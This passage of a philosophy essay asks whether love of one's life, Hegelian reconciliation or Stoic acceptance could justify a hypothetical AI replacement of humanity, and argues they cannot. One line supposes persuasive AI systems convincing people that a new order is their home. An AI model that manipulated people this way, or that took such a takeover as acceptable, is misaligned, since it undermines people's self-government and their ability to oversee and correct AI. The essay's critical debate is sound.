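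Moravec's comfortable retirement is a harder case, because pensioners with plenty of money and nothing to contribute might be well looked after without being members of the community that looks after them. In Moravec's 1994 version, only humans can vote, so they still shape the laws they live under, at least on Earth. But in that world AI has not yet fully replaced them. Once the machines made all the decisions, people would need some other way to belong, such as looking after one another or having a real chance to appeal.

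Another danger is that those who benefit from a new order will tell everyone else that it is a home. Persuasive AI systems might convince nearly everyone. On Hegel's view, those people could still be mistaken, because feeling at home in a world doesn't make it a home.

### Being glad of what came from it

The philosopher R. Jay Wallace describes a different route from attachment to acceptance in *The View from Here* (2013). He discusses a girl who decides to have a baby at fourteen, although she could have given a child a much better start later on. Years afterwards she loves her child and can't wish, on balance, that she had waited, because then this child would never have existed. The reasoning goes like this:

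1. She loves her child, and so is glad on balance that the child exists.
2. The child would not have existed if she had waited.
3. So she is committed to being glad on balance that she didn't wait.

By "affirming" something, Wallace means being glad of it on balance. This doesn't require the mother to think her decision was justified. She can still believe it was a mistake and advise her own daughter to wait.

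Wallace thinks this commitment applies widely, because people love lives and projects that could not have existed without serious injustice, such as scholarship at universities that depend on an unequal distribution of wealth. If they affirm their own lives, he argues, they are committed to affirming the injustice too, even though it doesn't deserve to be affirmed. He regards this as a disturbing fact about attachment, not as a defence of injustice.

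Suppose Rosa is born in Lima in 2065 to parents who met only because AI replaced humanity in 2040, and she loves her life. On Wallace's view, she is committed to being glad on balance that the replacement happened. The same would be true of a conscious AI successor that loved its own life.

All this gladness doesn't support successionism. Rosa would be just as committed if her parents had met in a refugee camp after a violent replacement. On Wallace's view, anyone who loves a life that a disaster made possible has to be glad of the disaster, so the gladness can't show that the disaster was good. If billions of successors have excellent lives, those lives may count in favour of the replacement, as Shiller thinks, but the successors' gladness that it happened adds no further evidence.

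People also can't adopt Rosa's attitude in advance. Moravec may have been right that objectors would get used to the change. A friend who told the fourteen-year-old that she would love the baby would probably have been right too, but that was a poor reason to have it then, since she would also have loved a baby born ten years later. In 2029, when the minister can still prevent the replacement, nobody yet loves Rosa, and the minister can't justify her vote by predicting that somebody will.

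Critics of replacement are also in Wallace's predicament. They love a human world whose history includes conquest and slavery, and hardly anyone alive would exist if that history had gone differently. If loving this world commits them to affirming what caused it, they have to affirm many things that were worse than a peaceful replacement might be.

That may be a reason to doubt the third step. A man whose grandparents met while fleeing a massacre can love his life and still wish the massacre had never happened, even if he knows that he would then never have been born. It seems harsh to say that he has to choose between loving his life and wishing the victims had lived. Attachments can also conflict. If the shopkeeper lost a daughter in the replacement and later had a grandson who owed his existence to it, her love for the boy would commit her to being glad it happened, and her love for her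 daughter to wishing it hadn't. It isn't clear that either attachment has to outweigh the other.

### Wanting what happens

The ancient Stoics gave advice that would apply to any unavoidable event. Epictetus told people to want events to happen as they actually do, instead of asking for events to match their wishes. Someone who managed this would never be disappointed, because nothing could happen against her wishes. The Stoics' deeper reason for this advice was that they thought nature was rationally ordered and that only a person's own character and choices were truly good or bad for her.

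Burton (2009), in *Stoic Reflections on Thomas Nagel's Account of Death*, applies this outlook to dying. Burton rejects Nagel's view that death is bad because of what it takes from people, arguing that death can't be evil because everything decays and death is a natural process. He relies on the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, who held that a person can lose only the present moment, since nobody can lose a past or future they don't have. Marcus also pointed out that people have already gone through changes like death, from childhood to youth to old age, and asked whether those were so terrible.

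These arguments aren't strong enough to show that nothing is lost. Smallpox was natural but still bad. If a person could lose only the present moment, a killer would take no more from a child of six than from a woman of ninety, which is hard to believe. Growing up is a change that the person survives. Burton himself writes that death reminds us that our time is precious, and it is hard to see how time could be precious if we lost nothing by running out of it.

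Replacement fits the Stoic picture less well than death does in one respect. In a passage Burton quotes, Marcus compares a dying man to an actor whom the impresario sends off after three acts. Marcus asks why this is so terrible when nature, "not a tyrant or a dishonest judge", sends the man away.

The shopkeeper could answer that a minister and some companies ended human control, and that they are much more like the tyrant and the judge. A Stoic would tell her to stay calm about tyrants too, because she doesn't control what they do. But he couldn't comfort her by saying that nobody had wronged her.

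Stoic acceptance also gives successionists no particular support. Someone who wants whatever happens would want a violent replacement as much as a peaceful one, and would want human continuation if that happened instead. Acceptance doesn't excuse people who can still act, either. The Stoics thought it reasonable to prefer health to sickness and to choose it when possible, even though they didn't count health as a true good. A Stoic minister in 2029 could likewise prefer human self-government, vote for the treaty, and then calmly accept the result.

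The practical part of the advice may still be worth taking. A man who stays calm after his house burns down is better off than one who can't sleep for years, but he has still lost his house, and his calm doesn't make that loss any smaller.

### Grieving and being at home

Only some kinds of reconciliation to the replacement are compatible with grief over it. A strict Stoic can't combine the two, because he thinks grief rests on the mistaken belief that something bad has happened. On Hardimon's reading of Hegel they are fairly easy to combine, since a reconciled person admits that her world contains real evils. On Wallace's view she can mourn what the replacement destroyed, but if she loves something that only the replacement made possible, she can't wish on balance that the replacement had never happened.

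Emigrants often grieve for the home they lost while accepting a new one. A woman whose country has ceased to exist may settle abroad, marry there and come to think of the new city as home, yet on some evenings still miss the old streets and the language her neighbours spoke. Her feelings are consistent, because she grieves for one country and is at home in another. Her grief would conflict with her new life only if she refused to learn the local language or make friends because doing so felt like a betrayal.

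Other emigrants never settle, and some are right not to, because the new country treats them badly. The same could be true after a replacement. If the successors treat people well and let them live as they choose, the shopkeeper may feel at home in 2060 and still keep her last polling card. If they don't, the fact that nobody could have prevented the replacement gives her no reason to make peace with them.
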